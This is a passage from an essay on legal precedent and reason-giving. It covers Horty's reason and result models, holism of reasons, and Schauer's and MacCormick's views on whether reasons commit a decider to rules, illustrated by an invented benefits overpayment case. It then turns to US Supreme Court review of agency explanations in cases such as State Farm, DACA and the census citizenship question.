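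Horty therefore regards the practice as implied overruling. Mullins agrees but thinks that this label alone doesn't show how limited the overruling is. An ordinary overruling removes the earlier case altogether, but after a restrictive reinterpretation, Case A still requires waiver for anyone whose case is at least as strong as that claimant's. Mullins calls this constrained overruling and argues that there are good reasons to reserve it for courts with the power to overrule. A tribunal without that power would still have to waive the debt in Case C.

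Mullins's remaining argument concerns the other precedents. Suppose that in Case D the claimant is seriously ill, the office made the mistake and she could have noticed it. The tribunal waives the debt, again citing only the office's mistake. A court that wants to refuse waiver in Case C then has to rewrite both precedents, adding the spending to the reason in Case A and the illness to the reason in Case D. Mullins considers a requirement to reinterpret related cases in the same way, where cases are related if they share a reason and at least one opposing factor. Under that requirement the court could make neither addition, because the claimant in Case D had not spent the money on necessities and the claimant in Case A was not ill. The more often tribunals rely on the office's mistake alone, in varied circumstances, the harder it is for a later court to pretend that they relied on something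 else.

Mullins is inclined to treat this as a requirement of coherence rather than a strict legal limit. A court that chose a different convenient reading for each precedent would look opportunistic, but it would not contradict the outcome of either case on its facts. A strict limit would let a reason bind beyond the facts of the cases that used it, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with the source of a precedent's authority.

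This defence works well for tribunals and lower courts. It is weaker for the highest courts, which may rewrite a stated reason and lose only some credibility. Even so, such a court in Case C has to explain why the reason stated in Case A does not mean what its words suggest, which it would not have to do on the result model.

Lawyers also disagree about how firm the line is in practice. Lamond himself says that a second common way of distinguishing is to rely on a fact of the earlier case that the court there did not use, and adds that for most purposes the label does not matter. If lower courts may do this and call it distinguishing, Mullins's limit on who may rewrite a reason protects much less.

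### When a factor changes sides

In both models, a factor favours the same side in every case where it appears. This conflicts with the holism of reasons, and spending an overpayment is an awkward example for the models. Suppose that in Case E a claimant discovered the mistake but left the money untouched, and a lenient tribunal waived the debt because the office was to blame. In Case F, another claimant discovered the same kind of mistake and rushed to pay a year's rent in advance so that the office could not recover the money.

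On paper, Case F has every factor that favoured waiver in Case E, plus spending on necessities, and no new factor favouring recovery. The reason model and the result model therefore both require waiver. Yet the claimant in Case F behaved worse, and the spending made her conduct worse. Switching from the reason model to the result model does not help, because nobody can tell which of two cases is stronger for a claimant without knowing which side each fact supports.

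One reply is that holism may be true of morality without being true of law. *Reasons Holism and the Shared View of Precedent* accepts that holism would threaten the idea of a ratio as a general norm if legal reasons were genuine reasons. But it argues that holism is problematic, and that legal positivists, who hold that law depends on social facts such as enactment and practice, can in any case treat legal reasons as merely conventional. On that view, a fact counts for one side because the legal system treats it that way, so a person's finances could be irrelevant under the Social Security Administration's regulation but relevant under its instruction for the western states. This reply is persuasive where the law has specified what counts. It is less persuasive where a statute tells an official to decide what would be unfair, because a convention that spending always helps the claimant would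 give the wrong answer in Case F.

Tribunals could instead divide the factor in two. Spending in ignorance of the mistake would favour waiver, and spending to defeat recovery would favour the office. Case F would then contain a new factor for recovery, which the tribunal could cite to distinguish Case E. The model allows this, since tribunals may introduce factors as new cases reveal them, but somebody must first see that the claimant's motive matters. Older decisions that recorded only "spent on necessities" would also have to be re-examined, and their files might not show what the claimant knew. The method resembles the generalist strategy of building exceptions into a principle, so Dancy's objection applies again. Ignorance of the mistake may be a condition under which spending is a reason, rather than part of the reason.

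For facts that vary in amount, Prakken proposes a weaker assumption, because it is often hard to say whether a particular amount favours one side. Savings of £2,000 might show that a claimant can repay or that she has almost nothing to fall back on. His alternative requires only a direction of change, such as that larger savings strengthen the case for recovery. He describes it as less expressive than the reason models but arguably easier to apply. It does not deal with Case F, because the direction changes there. More spending helps the claimant if she acted in good faith and hurts her if she acted in bad faith.

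The reason model also has difficulty with amounts. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) reports that when Horty extended the model to facts that come in degrees, it unexpectedly became equivalent to the result model, because small differences can serve as new reasons. If the claimant in a precedent had savings of £2,000, a later tribunal could refuse waiver because the new claimant has at least £2,001, which was not true of the first. Horty proposes a modification that keeps the two models distinct.

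One can answer holism more directly by recording how a fact came to matter. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, add a layer of concepts between the basic facts and the outcome. In their example, two parents, Jo and Jack, treat each other's decisions as precedents. Emma has folded her clothes but thrown her toys on the floor, and she has handed in her homework but been inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, that she misbehaved at school, and that good behaviour at home matters more, so Emma gets ice cream. Max then asks for some too. He made his bed, but he interrupted his teacher.

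The two children have no basic fact in common, so the original model leaves Jack free to refuse. With the extra layer, both children count as having behaved at home and misbehaved at school. Jo has already ranked the good behaviour above the bad, so Jack must say yes. Similarly, a tribunal that waived a debt because a clerk misread a form could bind a later tribunal in a case where a computer made the error, if both tribunals accept that each error counts as a mistake by the office.

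In a variation on the story that bears more closely on holism, Emma folds her clothes, hands in her homework and is inattentive in class. Jo decides that the homework means she behaved at school, and allows ice cream because she behaved at home. Handing in homework is not a reason for ice cream in this family, since the parents expect it, but it prevents the inattention from counting against her. Dancy calls such a condition an enabler.

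Canavotto and Horty concede that the standard model cannot represent this. It records only that folding clothes outranks inattention, so it would require ice cream for a child who folded his clothes, was inattentive and did no homework, even though Jo never decided such a case. The layered account leaves Jack free to refuse, because this child misbehaved at school. If applied to overpayments, the same account could let a claimant's spending support waiver only if she did not know of the mistake. The claimant in Case F does not meet that condition, so her spending would not help her, and the tribunal would not have to invent two kinds of spending.

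Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, objects that these intermediate concepts are not part of the law. In his view, legislation and leading cases establish the issues, but the people who build the models create the layers below them, and judges might not acknowledge those layers. Canavotto and Horty do not dispute this for the trade secrets cases he has in mind. They reply that any precedent, including one about basic facts, has force only where decision-makers broadly agree on what is relevant, and that people often agree about intermediate concepts.

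Bench-Capon's objection is weaker for overpayments, where courts use some of these concepts themselves. The High Court treated good faith as relevant in K's case, so a tribunal would not need a model-builder to supply that concept, but it would still need to know which facts good faith enables. Canavotto and Horty offer no general definition of an enabler and leave the question to future work.

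## Does giving a reason commit the decider to a general rule?

In Horty's model, a tribunal that waives one debt because the office made the mistake has ranked that factor for every later claimant. This effect on later cases is an assumption of the model. Schauer argues for it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), and first did so in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons".

He starts by observing that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies something about every day with such a forecast. When the US Supreme Court struck down school segregation in Topeka, Kansas, on the ground that separate schools are inherently unequal, its reason covered segregated schools everywhere.

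Schauer next argues that people who give a reason commit themselves, at least presumptively, to following it in the other cases it covers. A donor who says he supports Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should expect a friend to ask for money for another charity that does the same. Schauer concludes that a court that gives a reason announces "what is in effect a rule" and gives up some of its freedom in cases it cannot yet foresee.

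### How far a reason reaches

Suppose the official in the invented case refuses waiver and writes, "You could have worked out the mistake from our leaflet." The office may have sent that leaflet to thousands of people, so the reason is broader than the decision. But the official might instead list all the facts of her case, down to the size of her savings and the date of the leaflet, and probably nobody else will fit that description.

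According to *Cristina Redondo sobre Razones y Normas*, an article on the legal philosopher Cristina Redondo, the philosopher R. M. Hare treated "specific" as the opposite of "general" and "singular" as the opposite of "universal". The official's long reason is very specific but still universal, because it names nobody and would apply to anyone who fit it. On this view, statements of reasons are always universal with respect to actions, but they can be more or less general. Schauer's first step therefore holds as a point about form, though how many other cases a reason covers depends on how the decider words it.

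When deciders give a reason for their reason, the decision usually has implications for more cases. The Supreme Court held Connecticut's ban on contraceptives unconstitutional because bans of that kind restrict privacy, and lawyers could then rely on privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. If the official adds that people ought to read what the office sends them, the letter also has implications for claimants who ignored an email or a notice about a change in the rules.

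### Why stating a reason creates a commitment

Schauer compares giving reasons to making promises. Both lead other people to rely on what someone has said, and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then go back on what was said. The argument is convincing for appeal courts, whose opinions lawyers read to advise clients. It is much less convincing for a benefits office, because the official's letter goes to one claimant, and the next claimant in the same position cannot have relied on a letter they never saw.

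Schauer's discussion of "unprincipled" decisions suggests a better ground. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that kept homeowners from selling to buyers of particular races. The Constitution's equality guarantee restricts only the state, so the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state once a court enforces it. Applied consistently, that reason would also cover a racist landowner who calls the police to remove a trespasser, and the Court was unwilling to go that far. People call such a decision unprincipled because a court that will not apply its reason to other cases seems never to have taken it very seriously.

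The same suspicion can arise about a private letter. If the office refuses one claimant because of the leaflet and a week later waives the debt of another who received it, with no other apparent difference between them, the refused claimant has grounds to think that the leaflet was a pretext. Nobody needs to have relied on anything for this suspicion to arise. If two different officials wrote the letters, neither was personally inconsistent, but the office is still answerable for the difference because officials owe claimants the consistency that the Court of Appeal required in 2005.

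### Same result, some weight or an explanation

The official who has cited the leaflet once could owe later claimants any of three things:

- the same result, so that everyone who could have worked out the mistake from a leaflet must repay;
- some weight, so that the leaflet counts against every such claimant, although other factors may outweigh it;
- an explanation, so that the official must say what is different about any such claimant who does not have to repay.

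Schauer takes the speaker in his umbrella example to imply that he will carry an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, which sounds like a commitment to the same result. His other examples suggest a weaker commitment. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has a reason to prescribe it to similar patients, but other reasons may outweigh it. The Oxfam donor can turn his friend down because the charities differ in some other respect, or because he has run out of money. So the argument does not establish a commitment to the same result, and Schauer does not claim that it does.

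Some deciders commit themselves to a general rule by what they say. After a boy suffocated in a pile of sand, the California Supreme Court refused to treat the sand as an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that lures children onto land and can make the owner liable, and explained why sand piles in general do not qualify. An official also states a rule by writing "we never waive a debt after sending a leaflet", but not by writing "you could have worked out the mistake from our leaflet".

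A commitment to give the same reason some weight in other cases looks easier to defend. The encyclopedia article *Moral Principles* argues that if rain is a reason to say that Smith will get wet, it is a reason to say the same of anyone else, unless there is a relevant difference, such as being indoors. A principle can therefore identify what is always relevant without determining what to do in every case.

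The exception is a bigger concession than it seems. If Jones is indoors, the rain stops being a reason to expect him to get wet, which is different from being outweighed. Similarly, if the office sent its printed leaflet to a blind claimant who lives alone, the leaflet does not seem to count against him at all. This is the holism of reasons again, and Schauer's argument does not rule it out.

Schroeder's *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* gives defenders of the idea that reasons have weight a reply. Suppose you see a man who looks like Tom leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and hurry away. If Tom has an identical twin, many philosophers judge that what you saw is no longer a reason to believe that Tom stole the book. Schroeder then adds a third identical brother. Concluding that Tom was the thief would now be an even worse mistake, which suggests that the evidence still counted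 for something when there was only one twin. He thinks we overlook such reasons because in conversation we normally mention only the weighty ones.

The leaflet may also still carry a little weight in the blind claimant's case, since he could have asked somebody to read it to him. But this preserves the commitment by making it very easy to keep. An official who favours a friend can say that the leaflet counted slightly against the friend too. To test that claim, a critic has to ask for an explanation of why the leaflet counted for so little in one case and so much in another.

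Schauer's argument does establish the commitment to explain. He observes that a court's words at least shift the burden of argument onto a lawyer who wants to escape them. A particularist can accept this much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy describes three attitudes to someone who judges two similar cases differently. A generalist might demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist might demand only a reason for treating them differently. Others would be satisfied if a relevant difference exists, even if the judge does not know what it is. Whatever its merits in moral philosophy, that last attitude does not help a claimant, who cannot contest a difference that nobody has described.

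An explanation is itself a reason, so it creates a further commitment. If the official excuses the blind claimant because he could not read the leaflet, a later claimant who cannot read English can ask why she should be treated differently. After fifty such letters, the office has lost much of its freedom, although nobody has written a rule and the next claimant may still raise something new.

### Is a presumptive commitment a rule?

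Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, would call what the office has produced a set of rules. She writes that judges establish general rules for the future both when they announce rules outright and when they state reasons from which future outcomes can be deduced. But future outcomes cannot be deduced from a reason that commits its author only to explaining departures from it, because such a reason does not require the same result in later cases.

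Schauer says only that the commitment is presumptive, and he makes the same claim about legal rules. Postema (1991), in *Positivism, I Presume?*, doubts that acting on such a presumption amounts to following a rule. He argues that a rule of thumb gives a person no reason to act when following it would not serve its purpose. What he calls a proper rule applies even then, because it excludes some considerations that would otherwise matter, including its own purpose.

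Suppose the office adopts the rule "no waiver after a leaflet" to encourage people to check their payments. A claimant is unconscious in hospital for the four months after her leaflet arrives. If the rule is a rule of thumb, the official can ignore it. If it is a proper rule, she must repay. If it is a presumptive rule, the official must consider whether her illness is a strong enough reason to set it aside.

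Postema argues that this presumptive method is indistinguishable from what Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism" and treats as its rival. Here "particularism" means a way of making decisions, not Dancy's view about principles. A decider who uses it weighs everything relevant, including the value of having people follow rules. The hospital case supports Postema, because an official who asks whether the illness is serious enough is already weighing it. Deciders may still differ in how strong a reason they need to make an exception, and an office that makes two exceptions a year is easier to predict than one that makes two a day. But this difference of degree does not turn a presumption into a rule that settles a case before anyone has looked at it.

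### Dancy on justification as narrative

Dancy denies that a reason supports a verdict by way of something more general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, he considers the remark "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it". He takes it to say only that the act is stealing and is wrong for that reason. On his reading, the speaker is pointing out a reason and not inferring anything, so the remark does not need the missing premise "stealing is always wrong".

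Nica (2013), in *Narrative and Justification in Moral Particularism*, sets out the positive side of this view from Dancy's *Moral Reasons* (1993). On this view, people justify a choice by laying out how they see the situation, so that others come to see it the same way. Dancy compares this to describing a building. A good description starts in the right place and brings out the prominent features in an order that shows how they are related, rather than listing every detail from left to right. He concludes that moral justification is "not subsumptive in nature, but narrative", meaning it does not work by bringing a case under a rule.

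On this account, when a father tells his son not to pick the neighbour's flowers, he is pointing out what matters most about the situation, which is that the flowers belong to someone else. Even if he says "stealing is wrong", he is reminding the boy of the kind of importance theft can have.

An official who thought like Dancy might write to the claimant: "You declared your pension correctly. When you checked the amount with us, we told you it was right, and you spent the money on rent and food. Our leaflet set out the calculation, but you had already done what we ask people to do." This account treats the telephone call as the main consideration and the leaflet as a minor one. The official has said that the call was enough to justify waiver here, but not whether the same assurance would be enough for a claimant who had first lied about her income.

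This weakens Schauer's conclusion, because if a feature can suffice in one case but not in every other, an official can offer it in good faith without having any rule in mind. It does not refute his argument, since the story still consists of features that other cases may share.

### What a critic can hold the decider to

Nica points out that this view is open to the objection that any appealing story would count as a justification. For example, a campaigner against abortion could show a touching film of a baby reaching for its mother's hand instead of giving arguments. Nica replies that Dancy's standard is the internal coherence of the account, not its emotional effect.

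But coherence is too weak a test for the benefits office. Another official could write to the same claimant: "You had a leaflet for four months and could have worked out the mistake from it. You have savings and a steady wage. A member of staff did confirm the amount by telephone, but the public should not bear the whole cost of that." Both letters are coherent, and both mention the call and the leaflet, so a critic who can test only for coherence has to accept whichever one the office sends.

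Even without a general principle, a critic can ask more than that. The claimant can show that what a letter says is false, because she never received the leaflet, or that it leaves out something important, as K did with the refusals in her case. Dancy can allow for this criticism too, since he thinks people learn from experience of other cases what to look out for. An official who never looked for those things cannot answer the criticism.

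Favouritism is harder to detect, because each letter may be accurate and complete when read alone. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dancy thinks we can rely on people to do what is right without principles, much as we rely on them to act sensibly. Such reliance is reasonable among people who know one another's character, but the claimant has probably never met the official.

The practice of distinguishing cases gives her a firmer basis for challenging the decision. She can compare her case with another, perhaps that of a man who received the same assurance and leaflet but did not have to repay, and ask how they differ. The official then has to give a reason that explains both decisions, and other people can rely on whatever difference the official identifies. Even the cruel parent who relied on a missing tooth will have to explain himself or herself when the other child loses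 one. A clever official can still choose a difference that is unlikely to recur, so a reviewer also has to ask whether the difference is relevant to fairness.

### MacCormick's universal reasons

According to Wu (2020), in *Justifying Particular Reasoning in a Legal Context*, the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick held that in law there is "no justification without universalisation". In his view, a person can act from a motive that applies to nobody else, but a fact justifies a decision only if it falls under a principle that can be stated universally.

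Wu illustrates the point with Bianca, a refugee child in a country where the law gives all minors free education. The state's lawyer cannot just say that Bianca alone has no such right, because the rule of law requires equal treatment of equal cases. The lawyer has to give a reason, such as that she is not a citizen, and that reason then applies to every child who is not a citizen. This holds even though Bianca, like everyone, is unique, because a justification cites only the feature that is supposed to make the difference, and other children can share that feature.

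MacCormick applied this even to a case that its judges called very unique. In 2000, the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one, because otherwise both would die. MacCormick still considered this a type of case, however unlikely to recur, and held that the court should reach the same judgment in any other case that matched it in all the relevant particulars.

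Dancy can largely accept the requirement when it is stated like this, since he says everyone agrees that different verdicts require a relevant difference. MacCormick's universals are defeasible, and he did not object to a particularism that merely insists on openness to new cases. Unlike particularists, though, he held that an exception becomes universal as soon as a court recognises it. Dancy thinks the exception shows only what might matter in another case.

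The office's decisions would seldom show whether the official followed MacCormick or Dancy. Suppose that, after the blind claimant wins, a second blind claimant turns out to have software that reads letters aloud. MacCormick's official starts from the rule "blind people are excused from reading printed leaflets" and finds that the software defeats it. Dancy's official considers afresh whether blindness matters in this case and finds that it does not. Both refuse the waiver, and both have to mention the software in the refusal letter.

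MacCormick's form suits law in particular, because officials act under statutes that are already universal. In *La argumentación silogística*, a lecture he gave in Alicante in 2007, MacCormick says that a justification must invoke the relevant universal legal statements as major premises and the particular facts as minor ones. This requirement is easy to meet, and an argument that meets it is often uninformative. "Officials may waive recovery where it would be unfair; recovery would be unfair here; so we may waive it" is valid but tells the claimant almost nothing, because everything in dispute lies in the second premise. To defend that premise, the official has to cite the telephone call or the leaflet. The universal statement behind that defence will then need an "unless" clause whose exceptions nobody can fully list in advance, so committing to the statement amounts to committing to explain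 departures from it.

### Agreeing on a reason without agreeing on a theory

Deciders can also limit their commitments by leaving deeper questions open. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 1995 article that judges often reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest principle that supports it, but disagree or stay silent about the fundamental theory that would justify the principle.

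Three members of a tribunal might all waive the claimant's debt because the office told her the amount was right. One thinks public bodies should keep their word, another hopes that bearing the loss will make the office more careful, and the third is mainly worried about hardship. They can sign the same decision because it does not say why the assurance matters. They also avoid the wider commitments they would make by explaining why it does.

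Agreeing on a result but not on a reason causes difficulty in later cases. If the next claimant relied on a wrong answer from a charity's adviser, the member who cares about the office keeping its word has no reason to help her, while the member who cares about hardship might. The earlier decision gives her lawyer little basis for an argument. Sunstein later argued that the Supreme Court should routinely give narrow reasons. Schauer cites this argument but has argued the contrary, because a court that decides so few cases ought to guide the lower courts.

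The case for narrow reasons is stronger when the decider has seen few similar disputes. Sherwin reports Schauer's worry that the facts of the first case distort the rule a judge makes from it, because vivid facts seem more typical than they are. An official whose first leaflet case involved an unusually clear leaflet may assume that leaflets are clear. Sherwin agrees that judges should prefer narrow grounds and treat their rules as tentative until the rules have worked in many cases. She adds that the habit of consulting earlier decisions partly corrects the distortion, because it shows the judge the facts of other cases.

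### How much generality a challenge needs

To contest a refusal, the claimant has to find a fault in it. She can do this more easily if she knows which facts the official relied on, and that matters more than how broad the reason is. If the reason is "You could have worked out the mistake from our leaflet", she can reply that the leaflet never came, that it did not contain her figures, or that the assurance on the telephone made it reasonable not to check.

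A letter can give her reasons that are too specific or too general. If the official recites every fact in the file and adds "in all these circumstances", she cannot tell whether the leaflet was the deciding factor, and no other case will ever be similar enough to compare with hers. "People with savings must repay" is a clear rule but too general, because the official who applies it has not considered whether recovery would be unfair to her, which the statute requires.

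A claimant needs a reason that could apply to somebody else, and an official or tribunal willing to answer when she points to a case where it was not applied. She does not need a promise of the same result in every similar case, or a theory of fairness, but she does need to know about the other cases. Lawyers can look up a court's earlier decisions, but a benefits office sends its letters to one person at a time, and a claimant who has seen only her own cannot ask why someone else was treated differently.

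## What must a US agency say for its decision to survive review?

US federal agencies publish many of their decisions, including rules for whole industries, together with their reasons. Anyone affected can compare those reasons with what the agency said before. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most federal agencies, also lets people challenge decisions in court and requires the court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law".

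That phrase does not mention reasons, but courts have long read a duty to explain into it. Justice Samuel Alito restated the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, with a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. By contrast, Kochan (2026) points out in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* that Congress, the courts and, for the most part, the president have no legal mandate to give reasons, and that the Supreme Court sometimes issues orders without any.

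Review under this standard is narrow. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, because Congress gave the decision to the agency, which usually knows the subject better. The available data often do not settle a policy question, and someone must then use judgment to decide it.

### Seatbelts and airbags

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (Justice White, 1983), shows how a court can review such a decision. In 1966 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were practicable and met "the need for motor vehicle safety". The statute let the Secretary choose the equipment and decide how much safety was worth the cost.

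The department's first rule, in 1967, required seatbelts in all cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The two kinds were the airbag and a belt that was attached to the door and closed around the passenger automatically. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

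Over some 60 rulemaking notices, the department imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed a requirement to install passive restraints. For a time, manufacturers could instead fit an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress barred the department from requiring it or accepting it as compliance. One Secretary suspended the requirement in 1976 because he expected public resistance, and his successor brought it back within months. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts, to be phased in from the 1982 model year.

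In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA rescinded the rule before it took effect. The agency had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use, so the rule's cost of about $1 billion was not justified. It also feared that an expensive, ineffective rule would turn the public against safety regulation. State Farm, a car insurer, challenged the rescission.

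White listed four defects that would normally make an agency's rule arbitrary:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it;
- its explanation is too implausible to put down to a difference in view or to expertise.

A judge can look for any of these without deciding what cars should contain. NHTSA had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, because its statement did not contain one sentence about requiring airbags alone. If people would detach the belts, that was a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, but not to give up on airbags, which the agency still described as effective. All nine justices agreed that this omission made the rescission arbitrary.

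The manufacturers objected that no agency can discuss every conceivable alternative. White accepted that, but airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the rule that NHTSA was abolishing, and NHTSA had found in 1977 that they saved lives at a reasonable cost. The Court held NHTSA to that finding, which the agency had never withdrawn, and so did not need to form its own opinion of airbags. Schauer similarly thinks that people who give a reason commit themselves to explaining later departures from it.

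The justices split five to four over detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual belts wore theirs. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars also had interlocks and their buyers were unusual, and the majority allowed this. But the majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working once somebody has reattached it. Since 20 to 50 per cent of motorists wore belts at least occasionally, there seemed to be grounds to expect a substantial increase in use.

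Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four, replied that NHTSA had expected some increase and had judged it too small to be worth the cost. He called the explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. He also thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes.

Rehnquist's objection is a good one. Anyone can confirm that a document does not mention an airbags-only rule. But to fault the agency over inertia, the majority had to assess the strength of the argument from inertia, which comes close to judging the policy itself. The majority had a stronger argument about belts that could not be detached. NHTSA had rejected them partly because passengers feared being trapped after a crash, although in 1978 it had accepted that their release mechanism was safe. Rehnquist agreed that the agency could change its mind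 but had to explain why.

### The grounds the agency gave

The manufacturers' lawyers offered the Court several reasons against an airbag requirement, including the difficulty of installing airbags in small cars. White refused to consider them because NHTSA had not given those reasons itself. He applied the rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), under which a court judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it.

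In that case the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The commission relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, and the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support it. The commission's lawyers then proposed a different ground, but the Court would not uphold the order on it, because a judge who approves a policy for a reason the agency never adopted is making a choice that Congress gave to the agency.

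Under *Chenery*, a decision can fail even if good reasons for it exist. Suppose the official in the invented overpayment case worked for a US agency and wrote only "Recovery did not seem unfair." The agency's lawyer could not defend the refusal in court by citing the leaflet and the savings, however good those reasons are, because they would be post hoc rationales, reasons the agency first offered after it had decided. According to White, however, courts will uphold an unclear decision "if the agency's path may reasonably be discerned".

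### A new Secretary's reasons

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered, among other questions, whether an agency's own head may add reasons for a decision after it was made. In 2012 the department had created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, or DACA, for people who came to the United States as children without authorisation. They could apply for forbearance, a renewable two-year promise not to deport them, which also made them eligible for work permits and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people took part.

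A federal appeals court later blocked a similar programme for parents, because it would have made 4.3 million people eligible for benefits that immigration law denied them. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the department that DACA had the same legal flaw. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke announced the next day that DACA would end.

A trial court in Washington found Duke's explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the rescission in place and defended it in a memorandum. She repeated that DACA was unlawful, but added that its legality was at best doubtful and that the department had policy reasons to end it anyway, such as a preference for leaving such relief to Congress.

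Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, refused to consider the added reasons. An agency that loses on its original explanation can elaborate on the reasons it had at the time, or make a new decision for any reasons it likes, following the procedures for new decisions. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so she could not add reasons missing from Duke's memorandum.

Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the bar on post hoc rationales applies to lawyers and judges, and that Nielsen was the official responsible for the policy. The Court was sending the case back to her department for the kind of explanation she had already written. If the only purpose of *Chenery* is to keep judges from making an agency's choices, Kavanaugh is right, because a court that relied on Nielsen's reasons would have relied on the agency's own judgment.

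Roberts wrote that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and he gave the rule three other purposes. If an agency must make a new decision to rely on new reasons, it has to answer to the public for them while people can still respond. Reasons given at the time of the decision are also less likely to be positions adopted to win a lawsuit. Finally, the people suing do not have to respond to reasons that keep changing. That was a concern here because Nielsen wrote nine months after Duke and after three courts had found fault with the original explanation.

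Duke's own explanation then failed for much the same reason as NHTSA's. The law bound her to accept the Attorney General's view that DACA was illegal, so the Court did not decide whether it was. But the illegality concerned benefits, and Duke could have ended those while keeping forbearance, which was the centre of the programme and which the department had earlier called "especially justified" for these young people. Her memorandum did not discuss that option. The government argued that it was reasonable to treat the two as linked. Roberts accepted that perhaps it was, but said that a possible reason for rejecting an option does not show that anyone considered it.

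Duke had also failed to consider how people had relied on DACA. They had enrolled in degree courses, bought homes and started businesses because of it, and they had some 200,000 children who were US citizens. The department might have answered that nobody should have relied on a promise that lasted two years at a time, or that other concerns mattered more. It had to weigh this reliance but did not have to reach any particular conclusion. Justice Thomas objected that the department should not need policy reasons to end a programme that was unlawful from the start.

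### Reasons that were not the real ones

Duke's critics said her reasons were too thin. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave a reason that would have been acceptable if it had been true. He announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A group of states and cities sued, and a federal court threw out the decision after a trial.

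In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Roberts found nothing unlawful in the citizenship question itself and did not fault Ross for rejecting the unanimous advice of Census Bureau experts. But the evidence showed that Ross had been determined to add the question before he had the reason he gave for it, and that his department had approached the Justice Department to seek a request for the data. NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* quotes Roberts as writing that accepting "contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

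A reason can justify a decision without being why the agency made it. In the other cases in this line, courts ask mainly whether the stated reason justifies the decision, but in the census case the Court also required it to be part of why the decision was made. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes Alito's objection that judges have no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

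Alito's worry would be serious if courts did this often, since most officials have some motive they don't state officially. Roberts therefore kept the ruling narrow. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones, and judges normally consider only the record the agency compiled. The challengers had obtained internal documents and testimony that few litigants ever see. If an agency invents a reason and leaves no evidence that it did, its decision will probably survive review.

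### Changing position

All these agencies were abandoning an earlier policy or practice, as agencies often do, especially after elections. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court set out what they must say when they do. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had not treated a fleeting, non-literal swear word as indecent, but then announced that a single use could break the law. The Court upheld the change.

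Under *Fox*, an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to prove that the new reasons are better than the old ones, and normally it doesn't have to explain more than it would for a policy on a new subject. It must explain more if people have relied heavily on the old policy or if the new one contradicts the agency's earlier factual findings. Schauer's argument supports a commitment of about this strength.

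*Wages* tested how much an agency must have said before it counts as having a position. Makers of e-cigarette products needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which received applications from more than 500 companies for over 6.5 million products. The companies in the case, which sold flavoured liquids, complained that FDA guidance had not required any specific kind of study, but that the agency then rejected their applications for lacking a randomised trial, a long-term study of users or something equally reliable. An appeals court agreed that the FDA had changed its requirements without warning.

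The Supreme Court disagreed. Alito acknowledged that applicants may have expected a less demanding standard, but held that the guidance had left the FDA free to decide what evidence was sufficient. The FDA had also shifted its focus from one type of device to flavours in general. Alito thought that even if this was a change, the agency had good reasons for it, because young people had moved to flavoured disposables when regulators acted against flavoured cartridges.

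The ruling rewards vague guidance, because an agency that commits itself to little has little to explain if it later changes its position. It also shows that this kind of review is weakest when an agency has not made findings that a court can hold it to. NHTSA and the Department of Homeland Security had made such findings, whereas the FDA was deciding its first large batch of applications under a new power. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that the Court did not decide whether the duty to explain a change applies to nonbinding guidance, because the parties had not contested the point.

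### What happens after an agency loses

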